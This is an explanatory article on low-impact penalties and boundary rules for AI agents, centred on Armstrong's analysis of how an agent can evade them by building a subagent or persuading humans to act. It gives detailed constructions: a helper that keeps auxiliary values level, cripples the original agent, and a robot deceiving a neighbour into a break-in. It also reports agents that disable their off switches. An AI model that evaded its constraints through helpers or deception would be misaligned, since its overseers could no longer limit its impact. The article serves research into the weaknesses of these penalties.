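# Evading Low-Impact Penalties and Boundary Rules by Acting Through Others

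## Low-impact penalties, boundary rules and acting through others

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an AI agent's reward. The penalty grows with how much the agent changes the world or its own abilities. AI safety researchers proposed several such penalties between 2017 and 2020, hoping to get useful work from a capable agent without first writing down everything people care about. A boundary rule instead forbids the agent to intrude on the boundary that separates the inside of a person or other living system from its environment, and through which that system perceives and acts. The agent may change everything else.

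Low-impact penalties and boundary rules each apply to a single agent. As usually written, they don't cover machines the agent builds or people it persuades to act. The agent can therefore follow its rule to the letter while one of those machines or people does what the rule was meant to prevent.

### A robot, a box and a vase

Suppose the owner of a household robot rewards it only for carrying a box across the living room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The robot has no reason to spare the vase, and will knock it over if going straight ahead saves a second. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used this case to describe a general fault in how people specify goals. The owner can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things that nobody thought to list. Amodei and colleagues expected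 side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people prefer and most disturbances move it away from that.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that an AI whose goal is to filter spam could meet that goal by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, and more powerful agents need more of them. They proposed instead to define "low impact" once, in general terms, and to attach the definition to whatever simple goal the AI has.

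Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds a reason based on how designers work. They rarely write the right reward the first time, so they watch what happens and correct it. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often also stay able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has written it down yet.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

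The penalties mostly use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each turn the world is in some state $s$, which includes where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action $a$, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a)$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

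Each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three turns away is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ now.

The Q-value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for the reward function $R$. The function $R$ need not be the one that determines the agent's actual reward. For example, a Q-value can measure how well the box-carrying robot could water the plants, starting from its current state.

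The last ingredient is a do-nothing action, written $\varnothing$. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that turn. They also give the common form of an impact penalty. At each turn the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline (the state with which one compares the actual state), $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. A penalty of this kind can give way when the task demands it. If the owner asks for an omelette, the robot has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the cost. The second saved by walking through the vase does not. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out both.

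### Baselines and rollouts

The agent's starting state is the obvious baseline, but it works badly when anything other than the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, many states can no longer be reached, and a penalty that compares the present with the start penalizes the agent for that. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt to avoid this penalty.

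The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes this incentive because the customer eats in that world too. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own successes. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt, where it would fall off the end and break, and rewarded the agent for lifting it to safety. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation on every later turn. Under several penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

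The stepwise baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last turn only. The penalty then counts each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. None of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline led the agent to put the vase back.

A one-turn comparison misses delayed effects, however. If the robot sets an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty falls due, and by the time it breaks, the breakage belongs to the baseline. The repair is a rollout, a projection of what follows from a state under a fixed policy, here the policy of doing nothing. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, and the robot pays for the difference at once. The original attainable utility method compared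 the two projections at a single later turn. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over all later turns, replacing the value $V(s_t)$ of a state by

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(\tilde{s}_{t+k}),$$

where $\tilde{s}_{t+k}$ is the state that $k$ turns of inaction lead to.

All of this depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, as it does in a grid of squares. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, and coffee spilled over the seats would not count as a side effect when compared with a crash. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna named the lack of a well-defined inaction as one of the obstacles to using such measures outside toy environments.

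### Three measures of impact

The attainable utility penalty charges the agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Turner introduced it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract the following amount from the task reward $R(s,a)$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr|.$$

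Here $n$ is the number of auxiliary reward functions, $Q^*_i$ is the Q-value for the $i$-th of them, and $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty. The term $Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)$ makes this a stepwise comparison. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are watering the flowers in the vase and ringing the doorbell. If the robot stands still, it could achieve 0.8 on the flowers and 0.5 on the doorbell. If it walks through the vase, those values become 0 and 0.55, because the flowers are gone and the door is a step nearer. The average change is $(0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a shortcut worth 0.1 is no longer the better choice, provided the detour leaves both values almost unchanged.

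Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, it counts a gain in ability as much as a loss. A robot that pockets a bunch of keys has broken nothing, but it is penalised because it could now do better at many goals. The penalty therefore also discourages acquiring power. Amodei and colleagues had already considered penalising influence directly, using an information-theoretic quantity called empowerment. They saw that this would not work because a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses offers a choice between two options, so it counts as a single bit.

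The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states built on Conway's Game of Life, using one auxiliary reward that a neural network had derived from random exploration. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary learner's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. The side effects measured were disturbed patterns of cells, and the agent had no opportunity to build a second agent in the game.

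Relative reachability looks at states of the world where attainable utility looks at goals. Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of turns that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With the discount $\gamma_r$ at 1 this is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. With a smaller $\gamma_r$, distant states count as less reachable, so a vase that the robot could glue together in an hour still carries a cost. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, over all $m$ possible states $y$, when one moves from the baseline $s'_t$ to the actual state $s_t$:

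$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; \text{Reach}(s'_t; y) - \text{Reach}(s_t; y)\bigr).$$

Averaging over all states makes the penalty increase with the amount of damage. Suppose a room has two vases, each combination of whole and broken accounts for a quarter of the states, and $\gamma_r$ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half the states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both raises it to 3/4. A simpler penalty based only on whether the baseline is still reachable would be at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken the first vase would have no reason to spare the second.

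The maximum with 0 in this formula means that the agent is penalized for losing options but not for gaining them, so the bunch of keys adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also tried versions of both measures that count gains as well as losses. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, it did so under the versions that counted only losses, when these were combined with the inaction baseline. It left the switch alone under the versions that counted both, but those versions also make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

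Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" ignores the agent's abilities altogether and tracks the world. The designers choose a huge number of varied quantities, for example the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let $V$ be the list of all their values, $X$ the event that the AI comes on and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. The impact is

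$$I = \max_{v} \bigl| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \bigr|,$$

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI maximises $u - \mu I$, where $u$ is its ordinary goal, capped so that no enormous gain in $u$ can pay for an enormous impact, and $\mu$ is the scaling factor. Nobody has to measure the billions of quantities, because the AI works from its own estimates. To give $\neg X$ a real probability, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sending the start signal through a noisy channel with a tiny chance of blocking it. They were open about a limit of the scheme: an AI that had already gained control of the world could set every quantity to the value it would have had anyway, so the penalty has to bite before that point.

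Each method also has the practical weakness that someone must choose its scaling factor. Designers can start with a penalty so severe that the agent does nothing, then relax it step by step until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the next step may take the agent straight from useless to dangerous. In SafeLife, agents did stop moving when the penalty was heavy enough.

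Recent work has borrowed parts of these proposals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility to worlds the agent only partly observes, and ranks it fourth of five objectives, just above the task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise baseline in a new side-effect penalty. Tests of language-model agents now tend to use more concrete measures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. It found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The check covers the agent's own tool calls, so it does not count what the recipient of an email does afterwards. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) applies the older concern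 with lost options to reading, and tests agents in settings where reading something can itself rule out a change they need to make later.

### Five ways of acting through others

Attainable utility and relative reachability are indexical penalties because they depend on what one particular agent could do. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review an argument by Armstrong that an agent can get around an indexical limit on gaining power by building a subagent, a separate helper that acts for the first agent's goal. The helper's new abilities are not the agent's own, so the penalty does not count them. Naiff and Goel regard helpers as one symptom of a wider fault, since the agent could just as well persuade a human to act for it. The twenty billion questions penalty is not indexical, so the figures it measures change in the same way whether the AI or a helper disrupts the stock exchange.

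The encyclopedia entry *low impact* illustrates its subject with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A household robot could use helpers more subtly. Its owner might want the carpet cleaned when the only carpet-cleaning machine on the street is in a locked house across the road, and the occupant does not want to lend it. A boundary rule forbids the robot to break in, and an impact penalty penalizes the robot for acquiring the means to open other people's doors.

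1. The robot builds a helper, a small machine that forces the lock and brings back the carpet cleaner.
2. The robot asks a neighbour to break into the house. The neighbour understands exactly what the request means, and agrees.
3. The robot tells a neighbour that the house belongs to its owner, who has lost the key. The neighbour believes this and forces the door as a favour.
4. The robot gives anyone who asks a true weather report: heavy rain all night. A burglar hears it, expects the street to be empty, and breaks in. The robot had no such plan.
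5. The robot persuades the occupant to switch off the alarm and hand over the key. Nobody breaks in anywhere.

The robot's penalty in each of these cases depends on an attribution rule, which determines which effects produced by other agents count against the agent under constraint. If only what the robot's own arm does to the lock counts, it is not penalised in any of the five cases. If every difference between the actual world and the one in which it did nothing counts, as under the inaction baseline when the penalty tracks the world itself, then the robot is penalised for what the helper and both neighbours do, but also for what the burglar does, and even a remark about the weather could add to its penalty.

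Armstrong and Levinstein had already described a case similar to the fourth. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, tips a very close election. They thought this large effect should still count as low impact, because nobody could have predicted it when the AI chose the apricots. Counting only foreseeable effects would excuse the robot if the burglar came as a surprise, but not if the robot knew burglars listened to its forecasts and it gave them anyway because they were true and people had asked.

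## How a robot can build a helper without paying the penalty

The attainable utility penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, but Stuart Armstrong argues that a clever enough household robot could still build a machine that forces locks and incur no penalty. His post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) works through one small case, and a companion post, *In theory* (2020), gives a general construction.

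### The corridor

A robot stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end. Its task is to press the button by moving onto it, which is worth 1. On each turn it can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. The top wall has alcoves every three squares, each with a glowing square at the back, and their depth alternates between one and two squares. A robot that reaches a glowing square gains the permanent ability to teleport anywhere. In this world, gaining that ability counts as becoming very powerful, and the designers want to prevent it.

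They use a single auxiliary reward, which pays 10 if the robot is ever on a certain red button. No path leads to the red button, so the robot can only get there by teleporting. How soon it could be there therefore measures how close it is to gaining the power. Armstrong leaves the numbers as symbols; take a discount factor of 0.9. A robot $d$ moves from the nearest alcove needs $d$ turns to get there and one more to teleport, so the auxiliary value of its position is

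$$10 \times 0.9^{\,d+1}.$$

The robot starts two moves away, where this value is 7.29. One move nearer, it would be 8.1, and one move further off, 6.561. With a scaling factor of 1, stepping nearer therefore costs the robot 0.81 and stepping away costs 0.729. (These figures compare positions after the move. Q-values count from the turn before, which multiplies both costs by 0.9 and leaves the argument as it is.)

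Going into an alcove would incur penalties of 0.81 for the first step and 0.9 for the second, which outweigh the reward for the blue button. Walking in a straight line is also penalized. If the robot keeps close to the wall, it comes within one move of the teleporter in each shallow alcove and is penalized 0.81 as it approaches and again as it leaves. If it walks one row further from the wall, it is three moves from the nearest teleporter when it passes a deep alcove, and it is penalized 0.729 once as the distance grows and once as it shrinks. The robot therefore zigzags, moving away from the wall to pass the shallow alcoves and back toward it to pass the deep ones, so that it is always exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter. This keeps the auxiliary value at 7.29 and the penalty at zero on every turn. Because the robot can move diagonally, zigzagging doesn't slow it down.

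Up to this point the penalty works as its designers hoped, but this depends on the layout. If the only teleporters were at the two ends of the corridor, every step towards the blue button would change the robot's distance from a teleporter, and a large enough auxiliary reward would stop it from moving. Turner replied in the comments on the post that this depends on how heavily the designers weigh impact against the task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) set out the original version of the attainable utility method, which divides the penalty by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing. The 10 then cancels out, so a step nearer adds a penalty of one ninth of the scaling factor however much the red button is worth, and the designers have to set the scaling factor high enough to keep the robot out of the alcoves.

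### A helper built to one side

Suppose the robot can build and program a second robot from nearby materials. It builds the helper in a square to one side, where it doesn't block the way to the alcove. The original robot stays two moves from a teleporter throughout. Its fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the alcove itself, and the helper, whether finished or not, doesn't shorten that walk. The auxiliary value stays at 7.29, so the robot incurs no penalty for building the helper.

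Once the helper works, the original robot does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so its penalty is zero whatever else happens in the world. Turner and colleagues had listed this as an advantage of the baseline, since an agent that doesn't act should receive no penalty. Meanwhile, the helper goes straight to the alcove, gains the ability to teleport, and teleports onto the blue button.

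The helper needs about three turns for this, two to reach the alcove and one to teleport. Building it is worthwhile whenever walking to the button would take more than three turns longer than building the helper. If the walk takes 30 turns and the construction 10, the helper presses the button on turn 13. At a discount of 0.9, that is worth 0.254, about six times the 0.042 from walking.

Turner asked how the first robot gets any reward when a different robot is on the button. Armstrong confirmed that he was assuming any robot there would trigger the reward. He added that if the first robot itself has to be there, the helper can suitably cripple it and then carry it there. The crippling keeps the first robot's chances of reaching the red button from rising on the way.

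Forbidding the robot to stand idle doesn't help much either, since it can move back and forth between squares that are equally far from a teleporter. The helper also has other ways to hold the auxiliary value steady. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the helper can take the first robot apart. If the penalty also counts losses, the helper can first commit to teleporting the robot to the red button within two turns if the robot ever asks, and then take it apart. Asking takes one turn and getting there takes two, so the auxiliary value is still 7.29. The robot never asks, but the auxiliary value depends only on what would happen if it did, so taking it apart adds no penalty.

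### The general construction

The corridor is a convenient place for this trick because a helper is no use there for reaching the red button. *In theory* drops that convenience and allows any set of auxiliary rewards. Armstrong assumes for the moment that the agent can build the helper in a single action, $b$, so that the effect of having a helper can be studied apart from the effect of making one. The helper has to meet four conditions:

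- It can see the agent's policy.
- It can dismantle itself, which puts the world back where it would have been without it.
- It has a working policy that produces no more of any auxiliary reward $R_i$ than the agent could get by doing nothing for a turn and then pursuing $R_i$, that is, no more than $Q^*_i(s_t,\varnothing)$.
- On the turn after the agent builds it, and on that turn only, it follows a fixed rule. If the agent has switched to the best policy for one of the auxiliary rewards, the helper dismantles itself. If not, it gets on with its working policy.

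The penalty for building the helper depends on $Q^*_i(s_t,b)$, the amount of $R_i$ the agent could expect if it built the helper now and then pursued $R_i$ and nothing else. The agent has no intention of doing so. The Q-value describes a hypothetical future, and the helper's rule is written for that future. Suppose the agent did switch to pursuing $R_i$ on the next turn. The helper would see the switch and take itself apart. The world would then be as it would have been had the agent spent the previous turn doing nothing, and from there the agent would collect exactly what it would have collected in that case. Therefore

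$$Q^*_i(s_t,b) = Q^*_i(s_t,\varnothing) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

so every term of the penalty is zero, whatever the scaling factor.

Standing still, the household robot could achieve 0.8 on the flowers and 0.5 on the doorbell. Suppose it builds the lock-forcing machine to these conditions. If the robot then turned to either task, the machine would fall apart and the robot would score the same as before. Neither value has changed, so the robot's penalty is zero, whereas walking through the vase would have incurred a penalty of 0.425. But the robot turns to neither task, so the machine detects no switch, crosses the road and forces the lock.

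One turn of obedience is enough because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent switches goals at once. The formula doesn't represent an agent that builds a helper, waits a week and only then starts pursuing the flower goal. From the second turn on, the agent does nothing, so its penalty is zero by definition. One commenter pointed out that the agent imagines changes to its own goals, but can treat the helper's behavior as known and choose a helper that responds suitably to those imagined changes. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

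Turner and colleagues had already found a milder form of the same weakness that involves no helper. They considered an auxiliary reward of 1 for every turn on which the agent is switched on, in a world where the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two turns. Disabling the switch on the first turn should incur a large penalty, since it gives the agent an unlimited future, worth 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. But an agent that idles on the first turn can still disable the switch on the second, so the one-turn comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Their model-free agent used this comparison and failed the test. They proposed rollouts as the remedy, but whether rollouts also deal with helpers is a separate dispute.

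### How safe are the assumptions?

The robot's policy covers every state, and the helper must find out within a single turn whether it has changed. This is plausible if the robot is a software agent, because the helper can read its code. A helper that could only watch the robot's arms might not be able to tell before its turn ended, because the first step towards the flowers might look just like the first step towards the door.

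In a related comment, Turner pointed out that the construction enlarges the set of things the robot can do. The robot can issue requests to its helper and load it with arbitrary non-Markovian policies, which depend on what happened earlier and not just on the present state. Turner considered this valid but wanted it stated openly. Armstrong replied that the robot's ability to manipulate anything in the eight squares around it already included all of this, and agreed that it was worth pointing out.

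In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues gave their agents five actions: up, down, left, right and nothing. These agents couldn't build a helper, so their good behaviour doesn't show whether a more capable agent would behave well. They also used auxiliary Q-values learned over 6,000 episodes, while Armstrong's proof uses the true Q-values. An agent that learned its Q-values in a world without helpers might badly misjudge how a helper would change them, and could as easily penalise itself too much for building one as too little.

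In a footnote to *In theory*, Armstrong says the helper doesn't need to dismantle itself perfectly. That sounds difficult for a machine, since glue sets and batteries run down. It is enough that the helper can assist or obstruct the agent by the right amount, so that the agent ends up with exactly what it would have had without the helper. Armstrong would be surprised if that value fell outside the range between the helper's most helpful and most unhelpful behaviour. If the target is 7.29, and the agent would get 9 with full assistance and 0 with full obstruction, a helper that assists with probability 0.81 and otherwise obstructs hits the target exactly. Since the helper can see which auxiliary reward the agent has switched to, it only has to match one value at a time.

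This seems right, provided the target lies inside the range. The helper can easily make things worse for the robot, particularly if the robot leaves itself open to sabotage, but it may not be able to make things better. If watering the flowers takes a charged battery and the robot used up the only one in the house on its helper, perhaps nothing the helper does can restore the 0.8. Armstrong expects a helper to be useful for most goals but allows that this may depend on the goal.

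The proof fails without the limit on the working policy. If the helper's ordinary work produced more of some auxiliary reward than the agent could ever get alone, the agent would best pursue that reward by giving no sign of wanting it, so that the helper kept working. This would raise the Q-value of building the helper, and therefore the penalty.

In the corridor the limit is no obstacle, since only the original robot can earn the reward for the red button. It is also only a small obstacle with the random auxiliary rewards in *Conservative Agency*, where Turner and colleagues gave each state a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A helper busy with something else lands on good and bad states alike and averages about 0.5 a turn, while an agent that could settle in the best of 20 states would expect about 0.95. The helper can do a great deal before it earns more than that. The limit matters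 more when an auxiliary reward resembles the task. If an auxiliary reward were given whenever anything pressed the blue button, a helper good at its job would break the limit.

A designer might hope to catch the helper by adding more auxiliary rewards. Armstrong thought that a rich enough set would turn attainable utility into something like the twenty billion questions, and would probably keep the agent from acting at all. Turner disagreed, saying that the set of all linear functions of a robot's camera pixels is very rich and that he saw no reason why it should behave like the twenty billion questions. They didn't settle the question. Nayebi's later proofs assume no specific choice of auxiliary utilities, except that they must differ from the agent's other objectives. That requirement is sensible for a measure of lost options, but it doesn't help against a helper, because the auxiliary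 rewards most likely to catch it are those that resemble the task.

Naiff and Goel also note that the agent must not control the helper once the helper begins to act, because the helper's actions would then count as the agent's own. A general-purpose machine that waited for orders would break this rule. The agent could order it to water the flowers, so the agent's measured abilities would jump on the turn the machine started running. Armstrong therefore insists that the agent design the policy first and build the helper around it, rather than build a general helper and then give it the right policy. Naiff and Goel regard the resulting restrictions as loose, which is probably true for an agent that can write software.

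### What the building steps cost

A real robot needs several actions to build another one. It fetches parts, joins them and loads a program, and the penalty applies on each of those turns. Armstrong expected most of the debate to be about these steps, and conceded that his case was most open to criticism here. He knew of some situations, such as the corridor, in which the robot can take every step without a penalty. For the rest, he relied on the general argument that a superintelligent agent should be able to avoid the penalty in most situations, because nobody has proved that it can't be done.

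Building a helper would incur penalties if there were no alcoves and the robot could reach the red button only with a helper's assistance. Suppose the helper needs five more turns of work and could put the robot on the button one turn after that. If the robot works this turn, the reward is six turns away and worth 5.31. If it pauses, the reward is seven turns away and worth 4.78. The penalty for working this turn is the difference, 0.53. The penalty for the next turn of work is 0.59, and the total reaches about 3.3 by the time the helper is ready, for a task worth 1. Each turn of work is penalized just as a step towards an alcove would be, because it brings the robot closer to whatever a finished helper could do.

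In the corridor, the robot avoids this penalty because a helper is useless for reaching the red button. But a helper would be useful for most auxiliary goals, such as watering flowers, which two robots will usually do better than one.

Armstrong later described a workaround in which the robot writes a delay into the helper's program before building starts. If the helper is finished on schedule, it holds everything up for one turn before becoming available for the auxiliary goal. If it is finished a turn late, it is available at once. The reward is then seven turns away whether the robot works or pauses, so the difference is zero. The same is true on each later turn, because the stepwise baseline compares the robot's work only with a single turn's pause. But the delay has to be hard to remove. If the robot could delete it instantly when it decided to go for the red button, the true value of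 working would be 5.31 again and the difference would return to 0.53.

The steps can incur some penalty, because any useful work disturbs some auxiliary values a little and the designers have to tolerate that. Building a helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than the other ways of doing the job. Armstrong makes this point about the inaction baseline, for which he gives a similar construction. Ordinary actions change the auxiliary values more or less blindly, and only something intelligent could bring them all back to their baseline levels. In such a case, the penalty gives the robot a reason to build a helper, because doing so is the best way to keep the penalty low.

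Nobody has proved that an agent can never build a helper without incurring the penalty. That tells us little about how often an agent will be able to do so, and Armstrong designed the corridor so that it would be possible there. But a designer who relies on the penalty to restrain an agent much cleverer than its makers needs some assurance that no sequence of steps produces a helper for little or no penalty. Neither *Conservative Agency* nor the exchange that followed Armstrong's post provides that assurance.

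### How tightly the helper is bound

A helper is of little use to an agent if it has to spend all its time keeping the agent's auxiliary values level. Flo, a contributor to the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, raised this worry when summarising the corridor post. On Flo's reading, if an auxiliary reward is no easier for two agents to pursue than for one, the agent can just build a copy of itself without the penalty. For other rewards, it can build something more powerful, provided the new machine commits to balancing out any change in what the first agent could attain. Flo was unsure how much freedom this commitment would leave the new machine.

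Armstrong replied that the helper makes no such commitment. It has the same goal as the agent that built it, the task reward minus the penalty, but the penalty is indexical and still refers only to the first agent. So the helper pursues the task while also caring slightly about keeping the first agent's penalty low, which it can do by strengthening or weakening that agent as needed. The first agent needs to build only one helper, because that helper can build any others that would be useful.

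Flo objected that building a machine that is going to weaken the agent surely carries a large penalty, unless the damage is reversible. This is correct for the turn on which the agent builds the helper. If the helper were going to cripple the agent whatever the agent did, the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal would collapse as soon as it built the helper, and it would be penalized for that. The conditional rule prevents this because the helper leaves the agent alone if the agent turns to an auxiliary goal straight away, which is the one case the Q-value describes. After that turn the agent is idle and its penalty is zero, so the helper can weaken it freely. Armstrong later made much the same point in the thread, saying that the helper seemed not to need any constraint except on its first action.

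Flo's second objection was that the agent could have built something more specialized. A machine that only waters flowers is presumably easier to build than one that can do anything, so an agent that puts its effort into the general machine gives up an easier way to achieve each of its auxiliary goals. Flo argued that this loss of ability should be penalized. But the penalty compares building the general machine with doing nothing for a turn, which wouldn't produce a flower-watering machine either, so the lost time cancels out. The only other loss is the material, which counts only if the helper can't give it back or make up for it in some other way.

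Turner didn't dispute that the construction works. In the comments, Turner wrote that the main open challenge left in impact measurement was that an agent can make the formal measurement of its power differ from its actual power. But Turner thought this was the more tractable kind of problem, and compared it to the easy version of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. That version results from a design choice, and fixing it doesn't require solving the much harder problem of writing down what people value. Turner expected that an agent's own power could be defined cleanly enough for the definition to still work when used in a penalty.

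Armstrong's diagnosis was less encouraging. He described the penalty as an instruction not to let the expected auxiliary reward change, on the assumption that the agent is about to start maximising it. The agent never does, so a helper that can tell whether the agent has started is free to do as it pleases, provided it would behave impeccably if the agent did start.

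## Which penalties a helper defeats

Armstrong's construction concerns one penalty, attainable utility with the stepwise baseline. Whether a helper also defeats other penalties depends on whether an agent can build one without being penalized, and on whether having it then weakens the penalty. An agent may be able to build a helper without penalty and still be as constrained as before. Armstrong examined both questions in a series of posts between 12 and 18 February 2020, and *Subagents and impact measures* gathers the results into two tables.

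### Building a helper and profiting from it

The "twenty billion questions" penalty doesn't stop an agent from building a helper. It tracks quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and a helper standing idle in a living room changes none of them. The penalty increases only when the helper starts to change the world.

Relative reachability fails to penalize building the helper for a similar reason. It penalizes the agent for making any state harder to reach than before, and building a machine need not do that. Armstrong assumes that the states leave out details of the agent and its helpers. If they recorded every part in the house, a motor glued into the helper might never go back in its box, and the agent would be penalized for losing access to every state in which the motor is in the box.

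Attainable utility is the hard case because the agent must first build the helper, though Armstrong thought a helper would probably defeat this penalty too. One reader objected that an agent able to build a helper must already have the power that the penalty is meant to prevent. Armstrong replied that the agent has enormous potential power from the start, meaning all the power it could ever gather by following its best plan for doing so. The penalty is supposed to keep the agent from turning that potential power into actual power. A robot surrounded by loose parts could always have built a helper, so the important question is how large a penalty it would incur by building one.

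Armstrong's first answer to the second question was that a helper gave the agent no advantage against twenty billion questions and a large one against attainable utility, while the result for relative reachability depended on the baseline. Krakovna replied that the difference between the first two methods might be due to the baseline, the measure of distance, or both, because twenty billion questions uses the inaction baseline and attainable utility uses the stepwise one. Krakovna suspected that twenty billion questions would also fail with the stepwise baseline, and expected attainable utility to remain effective with the inaction baseline.

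Armstrong accepted the point in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) and considered the two choices separately. Krakovna's suspicion about twenty billion questions was correct, and the expectation about attainable utility was half right.

### The stepwise baseline

All the penalties in question measure a distance $d(s_t; s'_t)$ between the actual state and the baseline. The stepwise baseline assumes that the agent did nothing on its last turn. If that is what the agent really did, then, in a world without chance,

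$$s'_t = s_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(s_t; s'_t) = d(s_t; s_t) = 0.$$

The argument holds whatever $d$ measures, whether that is abilities, reachable states or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent with a helper only has to do nothing. The helper can then pursue the task without restriction, as long as it ensures that the agent can keep doing nothing.

Suppose the household robot switches on its lock-forcing machine on turn 10 and doesn't move again. The machine crosses the road on turn 11 and breaks the lock on turn 12. Suppose too that the designers anticipated this and included the number of broken locks on the street among the quantities they track. On turn 12 that number rises from 0 to 1. But the stepwise baseline for turn 12 is the world in which the robot stood still on that turn, which is what actually happened, so the baseline also has one broken lock and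 the robot receives no penalty. In the inaction baseline there was never a machine, so the number is 0 and the robot is penalized for a difference of 1.

When the environment is partly random, the penalty doesn't vanish completely. Armstrong notes that it then mixes the agent's impact with that randomness. An idle robot would still be penalized because standing still can lead to different outcomes, but that would be true without a helper too.

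Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the underlying fault is that the baseline ignores everything the agent did before its last turn. Krakovna made the same observation in reply to Armstrong, and saw little use in studying helpers under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, because it misses every delayed effect anyway. That criticism of the example is fair, but researchers have used this version. The penalty in the SafeLife experiments and the one Turner and colleagues gave their model-free agent both compare single turns.

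A more recent penalty compares single turns and avoids the collapse. Nayebi's extension of attainable utility looks at the agent's beliefs about the world before and after its turn. Each of $k$ auxiliary functions gives a value between 0 and 1 to a state of the world. If the agent's beliefs give the $i$-th function an expected value of $m_i$ before the turn and $m'_i$ after it, the penalty is

$$\frac{|m'_1 - m_1| + \dots + |m'_k - m_k|}{k}.$$

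Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is the world one turn earlier. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or shut down, and it has no turn on which to idle while a helper works. If designers applied the formula on every turn of a longer game, it would penalize the robot even when it idled while a helper worked. Suppose the only auxiliary function is 1 when the door across the road is locked and 0 when it isn't. If the robot is sure beforehand that the door is locked and 90% sure afterwards that it is open, the penalty is 0.9, even though the robot stood still. The robot would get the same penalty if the occupant unlocked the door to go shopping, and could avoid it by keeping the occupant indoors.

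### Penalties on the state of the world

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, so nothing the agent does can change it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a slightly different baseline, in which the AI is never turned on. The two can differ because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Both are independent of the agent's actions, which is all the argument about helpers requires. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods of this kind still commonly use a world in which the agent takes no action as a reference point.

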